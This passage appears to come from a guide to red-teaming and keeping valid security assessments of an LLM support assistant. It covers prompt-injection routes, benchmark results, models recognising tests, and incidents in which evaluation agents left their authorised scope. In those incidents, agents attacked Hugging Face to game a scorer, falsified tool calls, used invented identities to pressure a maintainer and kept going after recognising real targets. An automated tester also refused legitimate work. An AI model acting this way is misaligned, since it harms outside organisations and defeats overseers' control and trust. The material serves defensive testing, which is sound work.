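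The longer path comes first even though the attacker may have to exploit all three weaknesses to complete it. This helps draw attention to chains of minor flaws, which a scanner would underrate. But the formula ignores how often the model complies, and it counts what the attacker gains at the end only as far as the severity scores reflect it. Lv and colleagues tested every path they kept, so the ranking didn't affect their results, but a company with less time needs a ranking that reflects what it stands to lose.

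Testers can first sort routes by what they reach. Among routes to the same goal, those with only fixed steps are the most urgent because they work on the first attempt. Routes in which only the model has to comply and the attacker can keep trying unnoticed come next. Routes that also need a person to act usually come later, unless an exercise has shown that people do act. Testers can break the remaining ties by counting how many routes each repair would close.

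For the support assistant, this produces the following order:

| Route | Variable steps | Evidence so far | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password | The model runs a command | 5% per ticket, or 99.4% over 100 tickets | Remove the password from the container and change it |
| Knowledge base | The model runs a command from an article | Fixed steps confirmed, success rate not measured | The same, plus a review of articles that come from tickets |
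| Approval | The model repeats a claim and an engineer acts on it | 18% for the summary, engineers not tested | Refuse administrator rights to anyone who isn't an employee |

All of these routes lead to administrator rights, so the company should close them all. It would start with the password, because that fix is quick and closes two routes. Reviewing articles is still worthwhile afterwards, since hostile text in the knowledge base could also produce false recommendations.

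Testers can stop following a route when they reach the goal named in the scope. They can also stop running trials on a route when a fixed control blocks it, provided they have tested the control directly and looked for a way around it. Testers have no reason to explore further from a new position that gives the attacker no additional access.

A route may also continue into a system outside the scope, such as the chat supplier's servers. The testers should show that step on the map, mark it as untested and not attempt it.

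The search for new routes has no natural end, because a graph contains only the steps that a person or program has thought of. A reasonable minimum is to examine every component in scope for ways in and out, under each starting position. Testers can then use the remaining hours on the positions closest to privileged control. The final graph should distinguish steps they tried and found blocked from steps they never tried, because both would otherwise appear as a missing edge between two nodes.

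## How long an assessment stays valid

The support assistant's attack graph is accurate on the day the testers finish it. A week later, an engineer might leave another password in the container, or the provider might replace the model. Somebody might also publish an attack that the testers never tried, which would weaken their conclusions even though the system had not changed. A report should therefore state what each result depends on, so readers can tell when it no longer applies.

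### The form of a conclusion

No test can support the claim "The assistant is secure." A defensible conclusion names the configuration, the date, the attacker and the effort. For the support assistant, an invented one might read:

> In 480 trials between 2 and 20 November 2026, the assistant never released another customer's record. It used model version 4.2 and the instructions of 30 October. The attacker could file tickets and send up to ten replies to each. The testers spent four working days writing eight wordings and ran each one 60 times.

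The configuration clause excludes any assistant with a different model, instructions, tools, permissions or safeguards. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports a browser test by Anthropic in which attacks on the model alone succeeded 3.70% of the time. With extra safeguards on, none succeeded in 129 scenarios. The second result is weak evidence of how well an assistant would resist attacks at a company that leaves those safeguards off.

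An assessment doesn't cover changes after its date, including changes in what attackers do. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google scanned copies of the public web and found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. An agent that reads web pages would have faced a more hostile web in February even if its owner had changed nothing.

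The attacker clause excludes people with more access, such as an employee who can edit the knowledge base. The effort clause excludes attacks that would have taken more time or skill to develop, and is the easiest to leave out. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned of Auto Mode, an automatic safety check in its coding agent. The testers ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded. Security researcher Johann Rehberger then wrote an attack specifically for that agent and succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts. He designed a web page that contained no harmful requests but led the agent to run his file by taking sensible steps to read the page.

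If the 720 runs were independent, the upper limit on their attack success rate would be about 0.4%. That limit could be right for the 72 scenarios, but it never applied to attacks outside them. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated attacker, recommends reporting the number of attempts behind each success rate.

### Which claims survive change

| Claim | What ends it |
|---|---|
| The container holds no administrator password | Someone changes the container |
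| The service account cannot grant administrator rights | Someone changes its permissions or the customer-records system |
| The model refused in all 300 trials | A new model version, new instructions or different text in the context |
| The testers found no wording that works | Someone finds one |
| This ticket extracted a customer's record on 12 November | Nothing, although the ticket may stop working |

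The company controls the container and the service account, so it can record every change to them and have a script repeat the checks each night. It has less control over the refusals. The 300 trials put the success rate below about 1.0%, but an update from the provider can invalidate that result, and the company may not notice the update.

The finding about the extracted record should stay open until a fixed control blocks the route, even if the provider updates the model and the ticket stops working. Nobody has repaired anything in that case, and the next update could make the ticket work again.

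### What replacing the model does

Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Agent Backbones*, compared 34 models in identical situations. They call the model inside an agent its backbone. In their definition, a model vulnerability occurs when an attacker who controls part of the model's context can manipulate its output or alter what the agent does next. If *C* is the context at some step, *m*(*C*) is the model's normal output and *C*ₚ(*a*) is the same context with an attack *a* inserted, the attacker exploits a vulnerability when:

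*m*(*C*ₚ(*a*)) ≠ *m*(*C*)

This is too easy to satisfy if read literally, because a model that samples its output may produce different text each time it runs on *C* alone. The benchmark avoids the problem by scoring each output from 0 to 1 on how close it comes to the attacker's goal.

Each test uses a threat snapshot, a record of one moment in an agent's work. It contains the agent's state, the full context at that moment, the place where the attacker's text goes and the scoring method. The harness can send a model the whole context at every call, so the snapshot is enough for testers to put a different model in exactly the same position without rebuilding the agent. For example, a snapshot might capture the moment after the support assistant has read Eve's ticket, with a score of 1 if the assistant's next output requests Bob's record.

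The benchmark has ten snapshots, each with three levels of defence: minimal instructions, stricter instructions, and a second call to the same model to judge the output. To collect attacks, the team ran an online game in which 947 people attacked seven models. They produced 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The team reran the successful ones on all seven models and kept the best seven for each snapshot and level, or 210 in total. Each model then faced 21 attacks per snapshot, at every level, five times over. That makes 3,150 outputs, and the vulnerability score is their average:

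*V* = total of the output scores ÷ 3,150

A score of 0.34 therefore doesn't mean that 34% of attacks succeeded, because partial successes count too.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest (best) score. Reasoning before answering made most models more secure, but made two very small ones less secure. Without reasoning, larger models had no significant advantage over smaller ones from the same family. More capable models were generally more secure, yet the two most capable, GPT-5.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking, ranked only eighth and fourteenth. Closed-weight models mostly did better than open-weight ones, though providers may run the closed ones behind extra safeguards. The ranking also changed with the type of task, for example between extracting hidden text and triggering a tool.

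A company therefore can't tell from a new model's size or general ability whether it will be safer in the company's own agent. The benchmark doesn't show this either, because it tests single steps and doesn't estimate how likely a poisoned document is to reach the model. Its confidence intervals cover variation between repeated runs of the same attacks, not uncertainty about other attacks. Attack quality made a large difference, with the 210 selected attacks scoring 0.56 on average and the weaker ones that the team released publicly scoring 0.18. The ranking is also becoming outdated, since Anthropic already offers Haiku 5.5.

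Later results support this. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler showed the same malicious websites to 26 models, and four made the fraudulent payment. An upgrade from the same vendor may change a model's resistance to attack a lot or hardly at all. On the Gray Swan benchmark, Claude Opus 5 was much harder to attack than Opus 4.8. But *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic in which the attack success rate over 15 attempts was only 0.8 percentage points lower for GPT-5.6 Sol than for its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

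Changing a setting can matter as much as changing the model, and a report that gives only the model's name leaves out the settings. In Cisco's tests with longer conversations, attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast succeeded 88.3% of the time with reasoning off and 43.5% with it on, according to SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*.

*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026), presented in October 2026, is a study of 14 models using a method described as adaptive and "isolated-variable". Changing one variable at a time suits a comparison of models. However, Salbego founded and runs ClawSecure, which sells security for AI agents, and leads its red team, so a company should treat the study as a vendor's evidence. It should check the versions, the harness and the number of attempts per model before using the study to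 choose a model.

### Changes that should trigger new tests

| Change | What it puts in doubt | Tests to run |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, host or reasoning setting | Every success rate | All wordings again, alternating between old and new versions if both are available. New attacks written for the new version. Ordinary tickets |
| System instructions | Success rates, including those for objectives that the edit did not concern | All wordings, plus ordinary tickets |
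| New tool | The attack graph | Forged calls to the tool, and hostile text in its replies and in its description. New routes from start to finish |
| Wider permission | The impact of earlier findings | Direct checks of what the account can now reach. Another look at every attack that was harmless before |
| New data source | Who can place text in front of the model | Text planted through the normal import process, and searches as users with different rights |
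| Accumulated memory | Results from a clean starting state | The main wordings, starting from a copy of the live memory. Attacks spread over two tickets |
| Newly published attack | The claim that testers found no working attack | A version adapted to the assistant, with 60 trials per wording |

A change that widens permissions is easy to overlook because the model behaves as before. Suppose a hostile ticket causes the assistant to request a deletion in 10% of trials, and the customer-records system always rejects the request. If somebody later gives the service account permission to delete customer records, the existing 10% result becomes a serious finding.

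The system's memory changes without anyone deciding to change it, so no approval process will catch the change. The company needs to schedule this test by date or by the number of notes saved, such as every 1,000.

New attacks matter most when existing defences aren't designed to detect them. The Hacker News' *New Agent Data Injection Attack Can Make AI Agents Misclick* (2026) describes an attack from July in which the hostile text contains no instruction. Instead, it imitates facts that the agent trusts, such as the name of a message's author, so the agent continues its assigned task using false information. Defences trained to spot smuggled commands mostly miss it. Passing trials with smuggled commands is therefore little evidence that the support assistant would reject a ticket that imitates an engineer's note. Vendors also announce new attacks. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* is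 the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has products to sell, but a company that relies on that model should still try to reproduce the result.

Cisco also suggests holding back a new model for review if the success rates of the most effective attacks against it rise by more than three percentage points. The rule is sensible for a provider that runs thousands of tests, but a company that runs 60 can't apply it. Testers would need about 1,060 trials with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 8%.

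### When a model recognises the test

All these tests depend on the assistant treating a tester's ticket as it would a real one. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) examined whether models can tell the difference. Twelve models read transcripts and estimated the probability that each came from an evaluation. A model's score is how often it would rate a random evaluation transcript above a random one from real use, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect judgement scores 1. The four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81. On some benchmarks, three leading commercial models gave an average probability above 0.83 that the transcripts came from evaluations.

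Those models were asked directly, and a model working on a task might never consider the question, though some do. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a leading model's alignment because the model said too often that it was being tested.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises mixed evidence on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that adding or removing thoughts about a test in a model's reasoning changed how often it took covert actions. Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that similar changes had at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Other experiments used a model trained to write a particular kind of code annotation only when it believed it was being evaluated. It sometimes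 wrote the annotation without mentioning a test, so a log that doesn't mention a test doesn't prove that the model failed to notice one. These experiments show that a model can recognise a test without saying so, but they don't show that this is common, because researchers trained the model to behave this way.

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a case closer to the support assistant. Irarrázaval invited the public to email his assistant, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, and try to extract a secret file. More than 6,000 emails failed. After about 500, the assistant wrote in its memory that the volume suggested "a coordinated security exercise". Obvious attacks at the start of a batch also made it more suspicious of later emails, so he switched to a fresh context for each one. If the emails had been independent trials, the upper limit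 on the success rate would be 0.05%. But a real attacker might send one email to an assistant that had seen nothing suspicious all week, and the experiment is much weaker evidence about that case.

A forum post, *A 30-model benchmark on tool-use exfiltration under naturalistic prompt injection*, reports that 37% of models sent a password to an attacker when the injection was obvious, and 73% when it looked natural. The models may have recognised the obvious version as a test or as an attack. In either case, testers who use only obvious injections will get results that make models look safer than they are.

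If a model recognizes that it is being tested, that casts much more doubt on a run in which every attack fails than on a successful attack. An attack that reaches Bob's record shows that the controls around the model failed, whether or not the model recognized the test. If every attack fails, the model may have been more careful than it would be in real use. A model may also be less careful during a test, revealing customers' details because it treats the customers as fictitious. Nobody knows the size or direction of the effect for a given assistant, so testers can't correct for it with a formula. A permission that blocks the request works equally well whether or not the model recognizes the test.

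Testers can make the assistant less likely to recognise a test by filing hostile tickets among many ordinary ones, using believable customer names, and avoiding words such as "test" in accounts and file names. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes another method, in which Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded pieces of real agent work and inserted an attack where a stranger could plausibly have placed text. The report warns that replaying a recording on a different model can produce unexpected behaviour. Testers should also compare how often the assistant mentions a test in the trials and in live use. A much higher rate in the trials is a reason to doubt a clean result, but a low rate doesn't confirm that the result is valid.

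### Annual and continuous testing

The NIST guide's suggestion of one penetration test a year, with scans in between, suits a system whose owner controls every update. If the provider of a rented model updates it unannounced on a random date, the change would go unnoticed for six months on average. NVISO also cites figures from HackerOne, a platform for reporting vulnerabilities, that show a 540% rise in valid prompt-injection reports in 2025. Some of that growth may come from more people looking for these flaws, but a year is still a long time to rely on one list of attacks.

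Running trials more often is cheap. Irarrázaval spent a little over $500 on more than 6,000 emails, or about eight cents each. At that price, 60 trials a week would cost about $250 a year. The support assistant does more work per ticket and its trials might cost several times as much, but that is still little compared with the cost of the 30 working days in its scope. If an update raised an attack's success rate from zero to 5%, one week's trials would have a 95% chance of detecting it. For a rise to 1%, the chance would be 45% in the first week and 91% within four weeks.

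The larger burden is the time people spend on alerts. With a false-positive rate of 2%, 60 trials a night would produce about 440 false alarms a year. Running the same 60 trials weekly would produce about 60, and a fixed check of the logs would remove most of those. Automated attackers also add clutter. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which one such tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another found 4,282. Many were rewordings of a few tricks. Staff should therefore group the results by technique before counting them or writing fixes.

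The same experiment shows how a test set can become a training target. The researchers retrained two copies of the model, each on one tool's attacks, then tested both on attacks that neither had seen. The new attacks succeeded on as many as 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger collection, and on at most 11 against the other. Chance could explain that gap with so few tasks, but the pattern appeared in three of the four setups.

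A company can make a similar mistake without any training, by rewriting the assistant's instructions until all 24 attack wordings in the test fail. The weekly attack success rate then falls to zero while a twenty-fifth wording still works. Public benchmarks also become less useful over time. TechFeed reports that Anthropic replaced an older injection benchmark because its models almost never failed it anymore. Bazinska and colleagues kept their strongest attacks out of the public release partly so that developers could not tune their models to those attacks.

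But testers need a fixed set of attacks to detect a change, because if the attacks differ from week to week, the results may differ too. The company should therefore keep a small fixed set that the people who write the instructions never see, and use newly written attacks to look for new weaknesses.

For the support assistant, the best arrangement combines nightly checks of fixed rules, a small weekly run of trials, the tests in the trigger table, and a yearly assessment by people who write new attacks. Continuous testing alone would mostly check for problems the company already knows to look for. The yearly assessment would be enough on its own only if the company hosted the model itself, kept it unchanged, and rarely altered anything around it.

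### An expiry clause for the support assistant

The clause needs a final date as well as a list of changes, because some changes go unnoticed. No study establishes the right interval. Anthropic published its results for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and for Opus 5.5 in September, so three months is already generous for a success rate. The company and the testers might agree on the following:

1. The result of a fixed check holds until someone changes the component it concerns. A script repeats each check every night, and a failure ends the result immediately.
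2. Success rates and clean runs lapse on 20 February 2027, or earlier if any change in the trigger table affects them. The product manager reports each planned change to the testers before it goes live.
3. The company runs 60 trials a week from the fixed set. One confirmed success suspends the conclusion for that objective until the testers have investigated.
4. A finding stays open until a fixed control closes its route. If no such control is possible, it stays open until a repair passes an agreed number of new trials. It does not close because an attack stopped working after a model update.
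5. Once a result has lapsed, the company may cite it only as a record of November 2026. It may not present it to customers or auditors as evidence about the current assistant.
6. The whole assessment expires on 20 November 2027, even if nobody has reported a change.

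## Keeping the test within its authorised limits

Every weekly trial prompts an assistant with working tools to misuse them. If a hostile ticket asks it to send a customer's record to an outside address and it complies, the record is actually sent unless something blocks it. The company's scope may forbid this, but a written scope does not control what the assistant does.

### Instructions and barriers

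Human testers have agreed to the scope and can lose their jobs or face prosecution if they ignore it. When they reach a machine outside the scope, they can phone someone to ask. An AI agent may not be given the scope, and if it is, the scope is only another piece of text in its context.

Keeping the test within its authorised limits matters whether an agent is the system under test or the tester. Testers deliberately provoke an agent under test into doing things it shouldn't. An agent that carries out the test is meant to attack, and it chooses its methods as it goes.

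An instruction to stay in scope, such as "Do not contact any system outside this network", makes a violation less likely. A technical barrier, such as a firewall that drops connections to unlisted addresses, is meant to stop the violation whatever the model writes. Testers can tell the two apart by asking what would happen if the model tried to break the rule.

Instructions do help models stay in scope. In a technical report published in August 2026, OpenAI measured how often its models attacked out-of-scope infrastructure during a hacking test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the harness and system prompt from its public products. These experiments were preliminary, and they changed the harness as well as the instructions. Even if a similar change cut the share of runs that leave the scope from 10% to 0.1%, the chance of at least one such run in the 1,620 trials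 planned for the support assistant would still be 1 − 0.999^1,620, or about 80%. In AISI's simulated tests, GPT-6 Astra also occasionally attacked systems outside an explicit scope list.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's report concerns an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must produce a working attack on a target program with a known vulnerability. OpenAI authorised only that attack, in an environment isolated from the internet, where agents could install software through an internal service. To measure the models' full ability, it had switched off the filters that block dangerous requests in its public products.

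In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

Both the instructions and the isolation failed. The instructions limited each agent to the specified vulnerability, but many agents couldn't complete their tasks that way and looked for ways to cheat. The isolation failed at the shared internal software service, which had flaws nobody knew about. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope but took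 part anyway.

OpenAI describes the agents as searching for the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. On either account, the agents left the scope to complete the task OpenAI had given them. Of the 898 tasks in OpenAI's tests, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Testers should therefore check that each task has an authorised solution, and let an agent report that it can't find one.

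Between 11 and 13 July, the agents got into parts of Hugging Face's live systems, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They also used a customer's account at another company, which OpenAI doesn't name, and took over an application that a customer ran on the cloud provider Modal. According to Fortune (2026), a Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", but the company still had to deal with an intrusion.

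OpenAI could have stopped the test earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs. On 27 June, an alert led staff to suspicious activity from an ExploitGym run, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. On 5 July, investigators found that somebody had taken administrator control of the internal software service. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet the next day. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

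OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym and shut down the research model behind most of the attack. It is restricting outgoing connections to approved destinations and adding separate layers of network isolation. It has also expanded automated monitoring of models' reasoning and tool use. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

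Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed that these changes are enough. Wijk and colleagues spent six days on the premises, but their agreed scope did not cover how well the safeguards work. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. The team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although it was one of the models involved in the attack.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

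Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs in response to OpenAI's first disclosure. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents across six runs. That is about one run in 23,500, but in each incident a model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

Anthropic had authorised the models to attack simulated networks that Irregular, an outside evaluation company, had built. In each exercise, the model had to break into a fictional company's machines and find a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but it set no limits on where they could look.

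The machines did have internet access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, so the barrier both companies relied on did not exist. The false statement in the prompt made this more dangerous because the models mistook real systems for part of the simulation.

One affected company happened to have the same name as the fictional target. Claude Opus 4.7 obtained credentials from it and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used to gain further access. In the remaining incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

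The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 noted that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded again that it was in a simulation. The research model stopped when it concluded that its target had nothing to do with the exercise.

Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. That fits the open connection well but is less convincing for the four runs in which Opus 4.7 carried on. If a boundary had depended on the model noticing it, the boundary would have failed in five of the six runs.

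Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day the review began, and contacted the affected organisations on 27 July. By the time it published, it had reached two of them, and neither had noticed anything, although the earliest incidents dated from April. It has promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on vendors. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-generated summary, adds that Anthropic temporarily halted AI training and made organisational changes. Irregular was also the evaluator in cases involving Meta and Google.

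### AISI's open internet connection

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs in which seven models tried to solve a security challenge in simulated networks. AISI had the developers' safety filters switched off. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and were directed at real people and organisations. No barrier failed, because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so they could download tools.

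According to Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script*, the prompt named the networks in and out of scope, but it did not say how agents could use the public internet or forbid them to deceive people. The environment did not enforce the boundary. In several runs, a configuration error also marked the intended way in as out of scope, so an agent that obeyed the prompt could not have finished the task. AISI notes that agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

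Most of the people affected were open-source developers. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public project and used invented identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. Agents also sent messages and files directly to other people. AISI has found no resulting harm but acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on someone's vigilance.

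Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures don't give a reliable rate, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on the code-sharing site GitHub, and later agents found and used them. Restoring the test machines to a saved state would not have removed this material, because it was on a public website.

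The actions began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July. Staff ended all the runs within an hour. AISI told GitHub before publishing its account and worked with the company to remove what the agents had left behind. AISI now requires a justification for any internet access and is adding finer network controls, live monitoring, and checks that each task has a permitted solution.

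Before AISI published, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic did not establish an industry pattern. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second independent tester disclosed further cases on the same day as AISI. The risk is evidently not confined to one laboratory. But all of these cases, like AISI's Astra simulations, came from hacking tests, so they do not provide a rate for a support assistant.

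### When an agent runs the test

In a study published in May 2026, the security company Dreadnode used an automated tester to run 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout in about three hours. A person described the goals in plain language, and an agent chose the attacks, sent them and scored the replies. The agent averaged one attack every 16 seconds, too fast for a person to approve each one, so any limits on such a tester have to work automatically.

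Help Net Security reports a success rate of 85% against Llama Scout, with several caveats. Llama Scout is a mid-sized model from April 2025, so the figure is weak evidence of how current leading models would fare. Kimi 2.5 both wrote the attacks and judged the results. Nobody has formally compared the agent with human experts, and co-author Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda said skilled people still do better at new chains of attacks and at deception that depends on context.

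The agent also sometimes refused legitimate work because its underlying model interpreted the goal as harmful, which left a gap in coverage. If an automated tester skips an attack, the report should list that attack as not run, or readers may assume that the target resisted it.

Dreadnode's agent targeted a model's answers, so it had fewer chances to harm outsiders than an agent looking for a way into a network. Dreadnode then took a questionable step by publishing some of Llama Scout's replies word for word, including malicious code and instructions for chemical synthesis, without coordinating disclosure with Meta. Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor about a problem and allowing time for a fix before publishing. Dheekonda said the work was meant for awareness and research demonstration, and argued that the attack techniques were already public.

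That is a reasonable defence of describing the techniques, but it doesn't explain the need to publish the full replies. Meta could not have repaired copies of the model that people had already downloaded, but it could have warned users or checked newer versions. Dheekonda had not tested whether later versions resist the same attacks. The parties to a commissioned assessment should agree in advance who may publish the results, how much they may include and whom they must tell first.

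### Rules of engagement for agents

In a conventional test, the rules of engagement define what people may do. When an agent takes part, the testers should turn as many of those rules as possible into fixed controls.

Network access should be off by default, except for a short list of permitted addresses. AISI's agents needed to download tools, but that didn't require access to the whole internet. Before the test, someone should try to connect from the agent's machine to an address the firewall ought to block. Anthropic and Irregular would probably have discovered their mistake this way. Each permitted service also needs its own security check, since OpenAI's isolation failed at a service the agents were supposed to use.

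If a permitted address belongs to another company, testers need that company's written consent. Hugging Face had no opportunity to refuse OpenAI's test. If a supplier doesn't agree, testers can use an imitation of its system, as with the courier's tool server.

The data and names in a test should be fictitious. Testers need to check that no invented company, web address or software package has a real counterpart that an agent could reach by mistake.

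Credentials should work only in the test environment and expire when the test ends. Ideally, each trial should have its own. Many of OpenAI's agents shared a single credential, which made it harder to keep them separate. But an agent can still use credentials it finds elsewhere, which these limits don't cover. The agents in the Hugging Face attack used credentials that other people had accidentally exposed online.

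Somebody should watch the test while it runs. AISI took three days to notice its agents' actions, OpenAI took 12 days after its agents reached the internet in July, and Anthropic took about three months. Monitoring is still necessary when barriers are in place. *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (Axios, 2026) reports researchers' view that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

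The agent must not be able to alter the records that people use to monitor it. Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, although all the examples they saw were small experiments. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. If a firewall's own log is stored where the agent can't write to it, nobody has to work out during an incident whether the agent altered it.

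The parties should write down the stop conditions before the test and name the people who can stop it. On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide whether strange behaviour in a hacking test was serious enough to end the run, which was hard because almost everything in such a test looks suspicious. A rule that testing stops unless someone can explain the alert makes this decision much easier. It will cause some unnecessary pauses, but an interrupted test usually does far less harm than an intrusion into another company.

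Anyone whose systems the agent reaches needs to hear about it promptly, even if the investigation is unfinished. Anthropic identified its three incidents on 24 July and notified the organisations three days later. Until then, the organisations did not know their passwords had been stolen, so they could not have known to change them.

### Whether isolation makes a test unrealistic

Real attackers can use the internet, so a test without it may understate what an agent can do. AISI gave this as its reason for allowing internet access. A model might also recognise an isolated environment as a test and behave differently. An imitation of a supplier's service may accept a request that the real service would reject, or reject one that it would accept.

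These problems are serious for a laboratory measuring the most harm a model could do, but they matter less for a company checking whether an outsider can misuse its assistant. The assistant normally needs only a few connections, which testers can provide or imitate. Blocked connections are also useful evidence. If the firewall stops the assistant from sending Bob's record to an outside address, testers can see from the log what would have happened without the firewall.

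The report must therefore state whether the live assistant has the same firewall. If the firewall exists only in the test, calling the result a successful defence would make the live assistant look safer than it is.

Realistic details can be dangerous, as when Irregular's fictional company shared its name with a real one. Testers can often remove the danger without losing the realism. For example, they can register the web addresses that the fictitious customers use. The addresses still look ordinary to the model, but any message sent to them reaches the testers.

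Some questions need the live internet, such as whether an agent that researches suppliers can cope with hostile pages it finds itself. Testers can examine these separately, in a small number of supervised runs with harmless attacks. They should have to justify connecting the agent to the internet, as AISI now requires, because the risk falls on outsiders who gain nothing from the test.

### Rules for the support assistant

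The scope already requires testers to work on a copy of the assistant with fictitious customers, but the copy may still contain real passwords and connections. The password route relies on an administrator's password in the container. If the copy holds the real password, a successful attack could give the assistant direct access to the live customer records. The company should replace the real password with a decoy that works only on the copied system. The other details below are invented too.

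| Rule | Entry for the support assistant |
|---|---|
| Network | The copy can contact the copied customer-records system, knowledge base and chat, and the model provider's service through a relay. A firewall outside the container blocks and logs everything else. The network team tests it on 30 October, and again after any change |
| Consent | The model provider agrees in writing to hostile prompts. Testers use imitations of the chat supplier's and courier's services |
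| Decoys | Every customer has a unique phone number and an email address at a domain the company owns. All passwords open only the copy |
| Credentials | The service account gets a new password each morning, which expires at 18:00. The account closes on 20 November |
| Monitoring | A tester watches the firewall and database logs while trials run. No account that the assistant uses can alter them |
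| Stop conditions | A connection to an unapproved address succeeds, real customer data appears, a log stops recording, or the assistant tries to reach a system that no ticket mentioned. Either tester can stop the test, but only the company's security manager can restart it |
| Notification | Testers phone the security manager immediately. The company contacts any affected outsider within 24 hours, even if it doesn't yet know the cause |

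When a hostile ticket tells the assistant to contact an outside address and its attempt is blocked, the testers can record the result and continue. If the blocked attempt was to an address that nothing in the ticket suggested, the stop conditions require them to pause until they understand why the assistant tried it.

At two minutes each, the 1,620 trials take 54 hours, or less than four hours a day over the 15 working days, so the testers can run them all while somebody is watching. The later weekly trials should use the same protected copy, updated to match the live system.

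If the testers use an attacking agent to write tickets, it should run in its own container and be able to contact only its model provider and the copy's ticket form. The form should enforce the limits of 100 tickets a day and ten replies per ticket. The scope also requires testers to stop once they have read one fictitious record that they should not be able to access. A person can follow that instruction, but if an agent is running the test, a program should watch the database log and end the run as soon as the agent opens such a record.
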